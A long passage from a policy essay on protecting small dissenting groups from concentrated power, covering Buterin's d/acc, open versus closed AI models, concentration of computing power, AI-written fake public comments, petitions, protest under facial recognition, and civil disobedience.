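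Buterin argues for combining defence, decentralization and acceleration by considering what happens without each. Without defence, giving everyone powerful tools creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. Without decentralization, people end up with something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Without acceleration, whoever cheats and finds a deniable way to advance gets ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works, as with the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but thinks it can't work forever.

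Defence-dominance, which might protect distant space settlements, could also protect a minority on Earth from a far richer ruler, but even a very good defence can fail if the defenders get no share of economic growth. Suppose a religious commune spends 1 million a year on defence, and an attacker must spend 20 for every 1 that the commune spends. Conquering it costs 20 million. A ruler with a budget of 10 billion who is willing to spend 0.1% of it to silence the commune has only 10 million, and so leaves it alone. If automation makes the ruler ten times richer while the commune stays as it was, the same 0.1% is 100 million, and the attack becomes worthwhile. To prevent it, the commune would have to spend more than 5 million or find a technology with a ratio above 100 to 1.

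### The argument from mountains

Buterin claims that, historically, decentralized and liberal societies have done best where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, where cantons hold much of the power and voters decide many questions by referendum. He thinks its mountains, as well as skilful diplomacy, helped it survive between large empires.

His other example is Zomia, the highlands from Vietnam to north-eastern India. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many hill peoples there descended from people who had fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. They grew root crops, which tax collectors found hard to count or seize, and moved their villages often. Marching an army uphill cost a valley king more than he could hope to collect.

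Scott says his account stops applying around the middle of the twentieth century, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills. Terrain had protected people for centuries without anyone maintaining it, until these technologies made it much less useful. Something similar could happen to encryption. In December 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, several US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. He was still waiting for the facts to become clearer.

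The examples also leave out mountains that protected oppressive practices. Afghanistan's terrain has frustrated several foreign armies, and the country's present government bars girls from secondary school. Hill peoples in Zomia captured slaves and sold them to the valleys. In Switzerland itself, the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small mountain canton, refused to let women vote on cantonal matters as late as April 1990, and the federal court overruled them that November. Mountains seem to have helped people resist outsiders, whatever kind of society they had.

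### What Buterin would build

Buterin sorts defence into four fields, two physical and two digital. The physical fields cover large threats, such as armies, and microscopic ones, such as viruses. Digital threats fall under cyber defence when nearly everyone agrees who the attacker is, and under information defence when people disagree.

| Field | Examples | Possible use to dissenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
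| Large physical threats | Solar panels, batteries | Power for phones and computers if officials cut the supply |
| Disease | Air filters, pocket virus tests, openly published vaccine recipes | Officials have less reason to ban meetings |
| Cyber | Software that mathematicians have proved correct | Membership lists are harder to steal |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | Public correction of official falsehoods |

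Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, shows how a defence can work without a central judge. The software explains each rating that a user gives to a note as the sum of several parts:

rating = overall average + how generous the rater is + how helpful the note is + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

In the model that scores Community Notes on X, praise from only one side of the usual political divide goes into a separate term for shared viewpoint and doesn't count towards helpfulness. A note appears only if its helpfulness score passes about 0.4, which normally requires support from both sides. X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

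Information defence protects a new moral movement's evidence better than its opinions. Fifty people who object to killing animals for food could use it to show that a slaughterhouse video is genuine, but not that slaughter is wrong, because a moral view that nearly everybody rejects can't win support from both sides.

Tools designed not to give their makers control also need funding. Buterin admits that d/acc frustrates many normal business models, and has long promoted quadratic funding as an answer. Under this scheme, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts. If a hundred people give 1 dollar each, the project gets 100² = 10,000 dollars, mostly from a matching fund, whereas a single gift of 100 dollars brings in only 100. Critics have told him that this turns into a popularity contest, in which well-known apps get money and the obscure software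 they depend on gets none. Quadratic funding also needs a way to stop one person from giving under a hundred names.

### Balance of Power

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin asks why the largest organisations did not take over everything long ago. Because of economies of scale, an organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress. Even if the ratio of their resources grew by only 1% a year, a twofold lead would become fourfold in about 70 years.

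He thinks two things used to hold leaders back. Large organisations lost much of their advantage to internal quarrels, poor communication and distance. Knowledge also spread, because workers changed employers, competitors took products apart and poorer countries learned from richer ones. For example, Britain had banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, an English mill manager, left for the United States having memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. Within a few years he was running a cotton mill in Rhode Island.

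Buterin argues that both brakes are weakening. Fast technical progress makes leads grow faster. Automation lets a few people run a worldwide operation, so large organizations are easier to coordinate. Modern products also let people use a technology without being able to inspect or change it. Slater could memorize the design of a spinning frame because he had worked with one, but someone who uses an AI model through a website sees only its answers.

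Mandatory diffusion is his name for using law to restore the spread of knowledge. He points to China's demands that foreign companies share technology with local partners, the EU's rule that phones must use a common charging port, and a US attempt to ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The ban would have helped spread workers' unwritten knowledge. A Texas court blocked it in August 2024, and the government dropped its appeal a year later.

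Buterin also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on technology that its owner has shared. A related idea is a Harberger tax on patents and copyrights. The owner declares what the property is worth, pays a percentage of that value every year, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. With a 5% tax, a company that valued a design at 2 billion dollars would pay 100 million a year. If it declared only 200 million to reduce its tax, a group of universities could buy the design for that amount and publish it.

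Adversarial interoperability needs less help from officials. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term for making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission, as sellers of cheap printer ink do. Buterin applies it to online platforms. Users value a platform for the other people on it, but much of its power comes from its app, which decides what they see. An unofficial app could show the same messages in an order the user chooses. If a social network buried posts about slaughterhouses, users could read them through such an app without leaving the network their friends use.

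Platform owners can block apps they haven't approved. On 5 December 2023, Beeper released an app that let Android phones send messages through Apple's iMessage service, which it had reverse-engineered. Apple blocked the app within days, saying that such techniques endangered users' security and privacy, and Beeper gave up before the end of the month. Apple's concern was partly reasonable, because an unapproved app could be built to spy on users. People who want the freedom to use such apps need a law that protects the apps from lawsuits and blocking, or a way to check the apps' safety themselves.

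### Does spreading AI spread power?

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, seem to spread AI capabilities widely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap held, no company could keep a given ability to itself for long.

But a comparison of released models leaves out what developers keep back. On 1 September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was giving only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. By early December the company had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz was writing as though closed American models had a large lead. So the open models may be further behind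 in the abilities that matter most for power than in general ability.

Computing power is much more concentrated than models are. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in their data and China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. Their data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

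Access to a model also doesn't give dissenters the machines to run millions of copies of it. Suppose the fifty dissenters each pay 600 dollars towards a 30,000-dollar AI chip that can run ten copies of a published model at once. A company with a million such chips can run ten million copies of the same model. Doubling the model's efficiency would double both numbers, so the company would still have a million times as many copies. The dissenters could instead spend the 30,000 dollars on renting a hundred chips at 3 dollars an hour each, which would let them run a thousand copies for about four days. But the owner of the data centre could refuse them or stop the work halfway.

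How much the government's advantage in AI copies matters depends on the task. Ten assistants bring dissenters close to equality in preparing a petition, because once it is clearly written and correctly translated, nine million more copies of the model would not improve it much. In a contest, however, additional copies keep helping. If the government answers each leaflet with a thousand messages, each adapted to one reader's worries, ten assistants can't keep up.

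Defensive technology can sometimes reach a point where more resources no longer help an attacker. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took some 200,000 lines and about twenty person-years. Where it applies, an attacker with ten million copies of a model is no better off than one with ten, because there is no error to find. The proof doesn't cover faulty hardware or a user who gives away a password. Still, AI systems that make such proofs easy to write might do more for dissenters than a fair share of the world's chips would.

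### Does wider access arm attackers?

The technologist Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that broad access to AI is the best way to let people secure their own systems. He thinks competition between several closed laboratories already reduces the danger of monopoly, and that open-weight models reduce it further. However, broad access could also help criminals and terrorists.

In software, the balance between attackers and defenders may change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in a 2019 paper that extra investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. If a program has 100 hidden faults, the dangerous ones are those that an attacker finds and the defender misses. When each side finds any given fault with the same independent probability x, the expected number of dangerous faults is 100x(1 − x), which rises until x = 1/2 and then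 falls.

| Chance that attacker finds a fault | Chance that defender finds it | Expected dangerous faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

Giving everybody a moderately good tool makes matters worse, but giving them an excellent one makes matters better again. The last row supports what OpenAI did with Astra, since defenders who get a tool early can repair faults before attackers find them. But the developer or a government then has to decide who counts as a defender, and police hackers would probably qualify sooner than a group the police regard as extremist.

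Diseases are harder to defend against because nobody can immunize eight billion people overnight. Buterin relies on filters, tests and fast vaccines, and on liability rules that would give people a reason to adopt them. He would let victims sue both the users of a harmful AI system and the owners of any equipment it hijacked. A laboratory that might have to pay for an epidemic would secure its DNA synthesiser much more carefully. He concedes that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

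If a warning sign appeared before the defences were ready, Buterin would support a temporary pause. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a component that disables it unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign a permission every week. The signatures would unlock every machine or none, so the signers could not exempt their own armies. He wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He calls this a stopgap because laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in about five years.

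Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. That seems to be the right crux. If one copy of a published model could start an uncontrollable plague, no amount of competition would make it safe to publish. If attackers also need materials, skill and time, defenders can try to limit those.

### Protection for local tyrants

Defensive technology also protects whoever is already in charge. The Taliban would benefit from a cheap way to stop drones and missiles as much as a liberal democracy would, and outsiders could then do little to help women in Kabul. MacAskill worries that the first settlers in space could permanently decide who may use other worlds. On Earth, easy defence could similarly make permanent a distribution of power that nobody chose or thought fair.

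One answer is that how much defensive technology helps tyrants depends on what it defends. Missile defence protects a territory, and therefore its government. A hidden phone with a local AI model, a water filter and a solar panel protect a person, including from that government, which could ban the phone but would have to search every house to enforce the ban. D/acc would do less for tyrants if it prioritized tools for individuals and small groups over tools for territories. Buterin leans that way in emphasizing decentralization, though his list includes both.

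Defensive technology doesn't settle MacAskill's worry about the starting point, because being able to defend property does little for people who have none. If defence were about to become dominant, it would matter a great deal whether land, chips and capital were shared out first, since doing so afterwards would be much harder. Buterin's funding mechanisms and diffusion rules favour sharing, but he offers no plan for redistributing computing power on that scale.

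### The case for speed

*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto, 2026) summarises a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, first broadcast on 25 March 2026. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs energy-saving AI chips. Under the name Beff Jezos, he also helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which holds that faster technological progress is the only way forward. The two argued about surveillance, concentrated power, and whether anyone can steer acceleration.

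The e/acc case against steering is partly about monopoly. A leading company's advantage is worth less if new methods keep making its products obsolete. Rules that slow development favour companies that are already in front and can afford lawyers, and any agency that chooses which technologies to speed up becomes a centre of power itself. Buterin supplies some evidence for this view in his second essay, where he points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model close to the best of its time for only 6 million dollars, although that figure leaves out the cost of earlier research. Cheaper chips of the kind Verdon wants to sell would also let more people run their own models.

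Buterin replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens the leader's margin. Suppose A begins with 1.2 units of capability and B with 1. If both grow by 30% a year, A will always have 1.2 times as much as B. If instead better AI speeds up the making of AI, so that each one's growth rate is 10% a year for every unit it has, then after eight years A has 30 units and B has 5. The worst case he considers is a sudden breakthrough that could let whoever finds it first make all the later discoveries before anybody else.

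Buterin and Verdon disagree mostly about how quickly rivals can copy a discovery. In the example, B would keep up if A's methods leaked to it every few months. Faster progress limits monopoly only if discoveries leak even faster, so Verdon's position depends on the diffusion that Buterin wants laws to protect. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports Buterin's view that building data centres more slowly would sacrifice little, because better algorithms will let today's centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. Of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that American voters decided on 3 November 2026, 28 proposed bans or moratoriums. Such bans might give people time to strengthen defences, as Buterin hopes, but Verdon has a good point about slowing down, because they would also protect companies with existing data centres from newcomers.

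### Letting a careful leader go first

Some people who worry about AI would rather concentrate it for a while. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. If governments can't agree on one, he wants a backup, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible. They would stop together shortly before building superintelligence, spend their lead on making it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

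Buterin replied on 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), that this is the same as openly seeking dominance. In both cases, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous and that its own members are the good ones, so it hurries to build the AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also expects that several groups following Plan C would race one another, each treating the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The laboratories' plans for sharing the benefits cover mainly their own countries and have no means of enforcement.

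His alternative includes a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. A large model processes text through a series of layers, so three countries could, for example, each hold a consecutive third of them. No country could then run the whole model without the others until it copied or rebuilt the missing parts.

Alexander would presumably reply that a careful company that declines to race leaves the lead to someone worse rather than dispersing power. This is correct if the race continues anyway and the winner gets a lasting advantage. But dissenters would have no leverage over the winner, careful or not. Buterin's followers also disliked the prospect of a monopoly. When he asked them on three social platforms in 2023 whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, large majorities chose delay,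 whichever monopolist he named. They were a self-selected group, and many had presumably followed him because they distrust central power.

### Which has to come first

Some defensive technologies could pass the strictest grade of the power test for a time. A solar panel, an air filter or a verified program keeps working after a government turns hostile, and no one can turn it off remotely. Such tools make abuse harder even if nobody can resist. But a dominant power could stop factories from making more, and it would grow richer while the old ones wore out. Encryption and verified software would last longest because people can copy them easily, though they still need hardware to run on.

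Rules that force AI companies to share their technology depend on rival powers, and they also help create such powers. The EU could make Apple adopt a common charging port because Apple wanted to sell phones to the EU's 450 million people. A group of middle-sized countries might similarly require AI companies to publish older models in return for access to their markets, and each would benefit from the others' demands. Every company or country that caught up would have its own reason to defend the rule. But if one country's AI industry no longer needed foreign customers, foreign regulators would have no leverage over it, and its own government might prefer to keep the technology for itself.

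Adversarial interoperability likewise depends on courts or competitors that can restrain the platform. Buterin's divided weights and weekly signatures need at least three bodies that do not answer to the same ruler. They also need a chip industry that cannot secretly make hardware without the lock.

These measures therefore prolong an existing dispersion of power, and might increase it in favourable conditions, but none of them creates it. All of them are weakest on computing power, where concentration is greatest. Chips take years to make and come from a handful of factories, so a government that wanted wider ownership could require it when chips are sold, for instance by reserving a share for universities, cities and foreign buyers. It would need to do so while the largest companies still depended on its permission to build, its power grid and its workers.

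## Protected channels for petition, protest and disobedience

Encrypted phones and verified software can keep dissenters safe, but to change laws, dissenters have to reach lawmakers or enough of the public to put pressure on them. Some channels require someone to answer, while others only let people speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Minnesota's community colleges, that officials have no constitutional duty to listen or respond.

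### What happens after people sign

| Channel | Signatures needed | What officials must do | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petitions on slavery to the US House, 1836–1844 | No minimum | Nothing | No law; the House dropped its refusal after eight years |
| European Citizens' Initiative, since 2012 | One million in a year, with a minimum in at least seven countries | Give a reasoned answer within six months | Ten answers by the end of 2023, and a few related laws |
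| Swiss popular initiative, since 1891 | 100,000 in 18 months | Hold a binding vote | Voters have accepted roughly one in ten |

In May 1836 the US House of Representatives voted by 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery without printing it or sending it to a committee. From 1840 it refused even to receive them. Petitioners responded to this "gag rule" by sending more. Historians' counts vary, but signatures rose from tens of thousands in the session when the rule began to several hundred thousand two years later. Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore compiled more than 8,500 antislavery petitions to Congress for a 2014 article in the *American Political Science Review*. They found that women collected at least 50% more signatures than men who carried the same request in the same places. The gag rule therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, since the movement was also recruiting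 very effective canvassers.

The rule also brought the abolitionists allies. John Quincy Adams, a former president who then sat in the House, did not support immediate abolition in the capital, but he spent years finding ways to present the petitions. Many northerners who cared little about slavery cared about their own right to petition. As in the earlier example of a ruler and two groups, the House had abused group B in a way that alarmed group A. The House dropped the rule in December 1844 by 108 votes to 80, but it still didn't do what the petitioners asked, and slavery remained legal in Washington until 1862.

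The European Citizens' Initiative gives petitioners a right to an answer. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must meet the organisers and explain what it will do and why. It can refuse to propose anything, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2019. A campaign for a right to water contributed to a 2020 directive on drinking water. Another, against the weedkiller glyphosate, led to a law that opened food-safety studies to the public, although the Commission later renewed the weedkiller's approval for ten years. In 2021 the Commission answered 1.4 million people who wanted to end the caging of farm animals by promising to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that date. The duty to answer gave campaigners a public promise to hold the Commission to, which the gag rule's opponents never had, but it did not produce a ban.

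Swiss officials can't reject a popular initiative just because they disagree with it. An initiative needs 100,000 signatures in 18 months, which fifty people could collect by each getting fewer than four a day. Most initiatives lose, as one against factory farming did in 2022 with 37% of the vote. But losing can still help a minority. In 1989 about 36% of voters supported abolishing the army, far more than the government had expected. Switzerland still imprisoned conscientious objectors at the time, but in 1992 voters approved a civilian alternative to military service by a large majority.

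Binding votes can also hurt minorities. The first initiative that Swiss voters accepted, in 1893, banned slaughter without prior stunning, and so banned kosher slaughter. Its supporters included animal protection societies and antisemites. In 2009 voters banned new minarets. Requiring officials to answer a petition is less dangerous than requiring a binding vote on it, because officials can give their reasons and still refuse.

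### What a petition is evidence of

Suppose a public board in a district of a million people proposes a new rule. If one resident in a hundred objects strongly enough to write, the board receives 10,000 letters. If one in a thousand does, it receives 1,000. The board can use the count to estimate how many residents strongly object, because writing takes time and people who don't care won't bother. If a company will send 10,000 convincing letters for a fee, the board can no longer use the count this way, because one person could have paid for all of them.

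US federal agencies must take public comments into account when they make rules (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to New York's attorney general, nearly 18 million were fake, and the broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced millions of them (Arbel, 2021).

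About 8.5 million comments came from that campaign, and a single college student in California, on the other side of the argument, apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the attorney general's report on a comment in the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier. Three marketing firms that supplied comments agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

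Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected this fraud because it was fairly crude. Many of the fake comments repeated the same wording. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford examined only the comments with unique wording, about 800,000 of them, and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal. His method assumed that somebody who chose their own words was probably a real person with a real opinion. Language models make that assumption unsafe. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for the poor, which made up more than half of all the comments the government received. Volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from human comments, and current models write much better. Weiss asked the government to disregard his comments after the experiment.

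A more recent case shows how hard it is to find out afterwards what happened. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the fees had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to staff, an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule. CiviClick says it did not use AI to write the letters in this campaign.

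Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were typical, the share of senders who knew nothing could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nobody can show that the emails decided the vote, either. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over the rules and that, according to the campaign's organiser, almost 40 local governments opposed them.

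Something similar happened with air-quality rules around San Francisco, where ten people told a newspaper they hadn't written the letters sent in their names. According to Green (2026), *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, regulators there have since recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The group behind the campaign, which denies using AI, claimed victory.

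Forged letters hurt a small honest group by drowning out its letters and by giving officials a respectable reason to ignore all letters, including real ones.

### Counting people, sampling them or answering them

California has tried to protect the count of public comments. Senate Bill 1159, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Agencies also need not treat messages from bots as if people had sent them. People may still use a chatbot to improve a letter, provided they don't write more often than an ordinary person would (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026).

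The last condition could be used against a few very persistent dissenters, who might well write more often than ordinary people. An agency that found them tiresome could decide that they were bots. Software that claims to detect AI writing would make this worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven such detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, acknowledges that AI has also helped individuals take part by drafting their comments. A refugee who needs a chatbot to write good English would be hurt most if officials came to distrust fluent letters.

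Checking who signed a petition is more reliable than judging its prose. Swiss local officials compare every signature with the electoral roll, and their checks helped expose forgeries by paid collectors, which became a national scandal in 2024. But verification also produces a list of dissenters, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that states may generally publish the names of people who sign referendum petitions. Zero-knowledge credentials could verify signatories without creating such a list. Accurate counting would still help large groups much more than small ones, because a small group has few signatures even when all of them are genuine.

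Governments can also consult a random sample of citizens, a process no company can flood with submissions. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens discussed abortion in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. After hearing from experts and advocates, 64% of the members favoured allowing it without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

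A random sample represents common opinions well but usually misses rare ones. An assembly of 100 residents would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of the fifty opponents of slaughter in the earlier example, so those opponents would need a right to appear as witnesses. The German-speaking region of Belgium partly solves this problem with a permanent citizens' council that sets the agenda for randomly chosen assemblies and takes suggestions from the public. The regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

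The best protection for a very small group is probably a duty to answer arguments, however few people make them. US courts already require agencies to respond to significant comments. Millions of comments did not stop the FCC from repealing its net neutrality rules, and in 2019 a federal appeals court mostly upheld the repeal. But the court ordered the agency to reconsider three issues. One was public safety, because the FCC had not properly addressed an argument from Santa Clara County, California, that emergency services depend on the public's internet connections.

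AI could flood this channel too, with thousands of different objections instead of thousands of copies of one. An agency could use its own AI to group similar objections and answer each group, but the software might put an unfamiliar moral argument under a familiar heading, where nobody would answer it. To prevent this, the agency could publish the groups and let people appeal if their argument was left out. The duty to answer objections is also weaker in moral disputes than in technical ones. A court can see that an agency has failed to consider fire engines, but if the fifty argue that slaughter is wrong, the agency can reply in one sentence that it is legal, and a court would probably accept that.

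### Why turning up persuades

Nobody can yet fake a crowd well enough to fool people who are there in person. Marching takes up a day and can mean bad weather and trouble with employers or the police, so it shows that participants care. Marches also disrupt traffic and trade, which makes them hard to ignore.

On 15 April 2009, Americans held protests against taxes and government spending that helped start the conservative Tea Party movement. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of these protests by comparing places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but should have had no other lasting effect on politics. Where it stayed dry, more people turned out, the movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester brought considerably more than one extra Republican vote.

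Disruption can also backfire. Omar Wasow (2020) compared US counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s and found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share, while those in which protesters used violence lowered it among white voters. Both studies concern large movements in a democracy with competitive elections, so they are weaker evidence about a sect of fifty people, whose march might only show how few they are.

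Advanced AI would have different effects on the disruption protesters cause and the risks they take. People who weren't there could doubt pictures of a crowd, and politicians would encourage them to. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Blocking a city centre would also matter less to an economy that ran mostly on automated factories elsewhere. But facial recognition makes attending much riskier. A protest is more convincing when people accept a high risk to attend, but if the police can identify everyone, only the bravest will come.

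Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law has to permit these uses, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each one, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The rules are looser when police record a demonstration and identify the faces later.

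The difference between live and later facial recognition mattered in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. Attending a banned march is far too minor an offence to qualify for the exceptions to the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition, but a government could try to avoid that ban by matching the pictures afterwards. On 28 June between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched in Budapest, several times the usual number, and the police later said they would not fine participants. The size of the crowd may have protected it politically. If the work of processing 200,000 fines also protected it, automation would remove that protection.

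International law goes further on paper. General Comment 37 (2020) is the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly, a right in the same covenant that East Germany ratified. It says that facial recognition can violate the privacy of people in a public crowd and that protesters may have good reasons to cover their faces. It also says that society should tolerate some disruption and that the right can cover collective civil disobedience if it is nonviolent. The comment carries weight with courts, but the committee can't make a government follow it.

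### Laws that people changed by breaking them

The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded Signal, argues in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) that people can learn a forbidden practice is harmless by seeing others engage in it. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy law had made gay relationships criminal until 2001. Marlinspike asks how voters could have decided to permit same-sex marriage if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s and nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. He says the same about marijuana in Colorado and Washington. He thinks free speech is not enough, because people want what they know, and talking about another way of life doesn't teach them as much as living it.

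In a passage reproduced in *Quote of the day* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the same process in stages, saying there has to be a period when something is still illegal but increasingly tolerated, so that people can see it isn't so bad. In *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation*, Schneier (2018) adds that gay people needed privacy at first to experiment and organise, although the public nature of their relationships finally defeated prejudice. He thinks Prohibition might still be in force if the US government had had modern surveillance in the 1920s.

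Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million want to do something harmless that the law forbids. If the police catch one offender in a hundred each year and most people take the risk, about 100 are punished, and thousands of residents know a cousin or neighbour who does it. If the police can catch every offender, almost nobody does it and almost nobody is punished, so the majority sees neither the harmless practice nor the harm the law does.

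Marlinspike also argues that a government that recorded everything could find an offence for which to punish anyone it disliked. He cites estimates that US federal criminal law runs to some 27,000 pages, so nearly everybody has probably broken some part of it. For example, possessing a lobster below a certain size can be a federal crime even if you bought it in a shop.

Marlinspike states the argument too strongly, because people can sometimes learn that a law is unjust without anyone near them breaking it. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in 1961 as part of a general revision of its criminal code, which lawyers had drafted with no mass movement behind them. Voters can also look at other countries, provided some country permits the practice. The argument also doesn't apply to laws that permit a wrong. British Quakers could give up slave trading without breaking any law, so perfect policing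 would not have stopped them. The argument applies fully to laws that compel people to take part in a wrong, such as the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, under which anyone who helped a person escape from slavery risked prison.

Still, lawbreakers often supplied evidence that reformers needed. The journalist Peter Wildeblood went to prison in 1954 for homosexual offences and then testified to the Wolfenden committee, which recommended in 1957 that Britain legalise private homosexual acts between men. His case shows that punishment doesn't always silence people, but a perfectly enforced law might have prevented him from living the life it prohibited.

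### What full enforcement would do well

Imperfect law enforcement protects criminals as well as dissenters. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, the Royal Navy captured some 1,600 slave ships over about six decades and freed around 150,000 people, but traders carried many more across the Atlantic. American police solve only a little over half of murders. Reliable detection of murder, rape, child abuse and bribery would be an enormous benefit, including to dissenters, who are often victims of violence.

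Full enforcement could also treat people more equally. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2010 Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though similar shares of both groups used it. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get rid of bad laws than to enforce them strictly. If the police had arrested everyone who smoked marijuana, including senators' children, Congress might have changed the law decades ago.

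Grant's method works only if offenders are numerous or influential and keep offending. It could work against marijuana laws, since about half of American adults have tried the drug, but not against a law that bothers only a small sect, because the majority would never feel it. The worse danger is that if everyone expected to be caught, people would obey, and there would be hardly any arrests to outrage the majority.

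One compromise would be to fully enforce only laws that protect a victim who hasn't consented. That would cover murder and leave private relationships alone, but it runs into the earlier problem of who counts as a victim, since the fifty who object to slaughter think animals do.

Governments could also reduce penalties as detection improves. If the police catch one offender in fifty and the fine is 500 dollars, the average cost of an offence is 10 dollars. If they catch everyone, a 10-dollar fine has the same average cost. Dissenters could then afford to break the law openly and pay each time. But governments rarely reduce penalties when they install better cameras, and even a small fine leaves a record that an employer might find.

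### Discretion, juries and automated penalties

Open civil disobedience can survive a state that catches every lawbreaker, but not one that makes breaking the law impossible. Martin Luther King Jr. argued in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, because this shows respect for law in general and appeals to the community's conscience. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and her arrest led to a boycott that lasted more than a year. If the seats had unlocked only for white passengers, she would have had nothing to refuse and the police would have had no reason to arrest her. So a rule that protects disobedience should require the state, where it can safely do so, to punish violations after the fact rather than build machines that prevent them.

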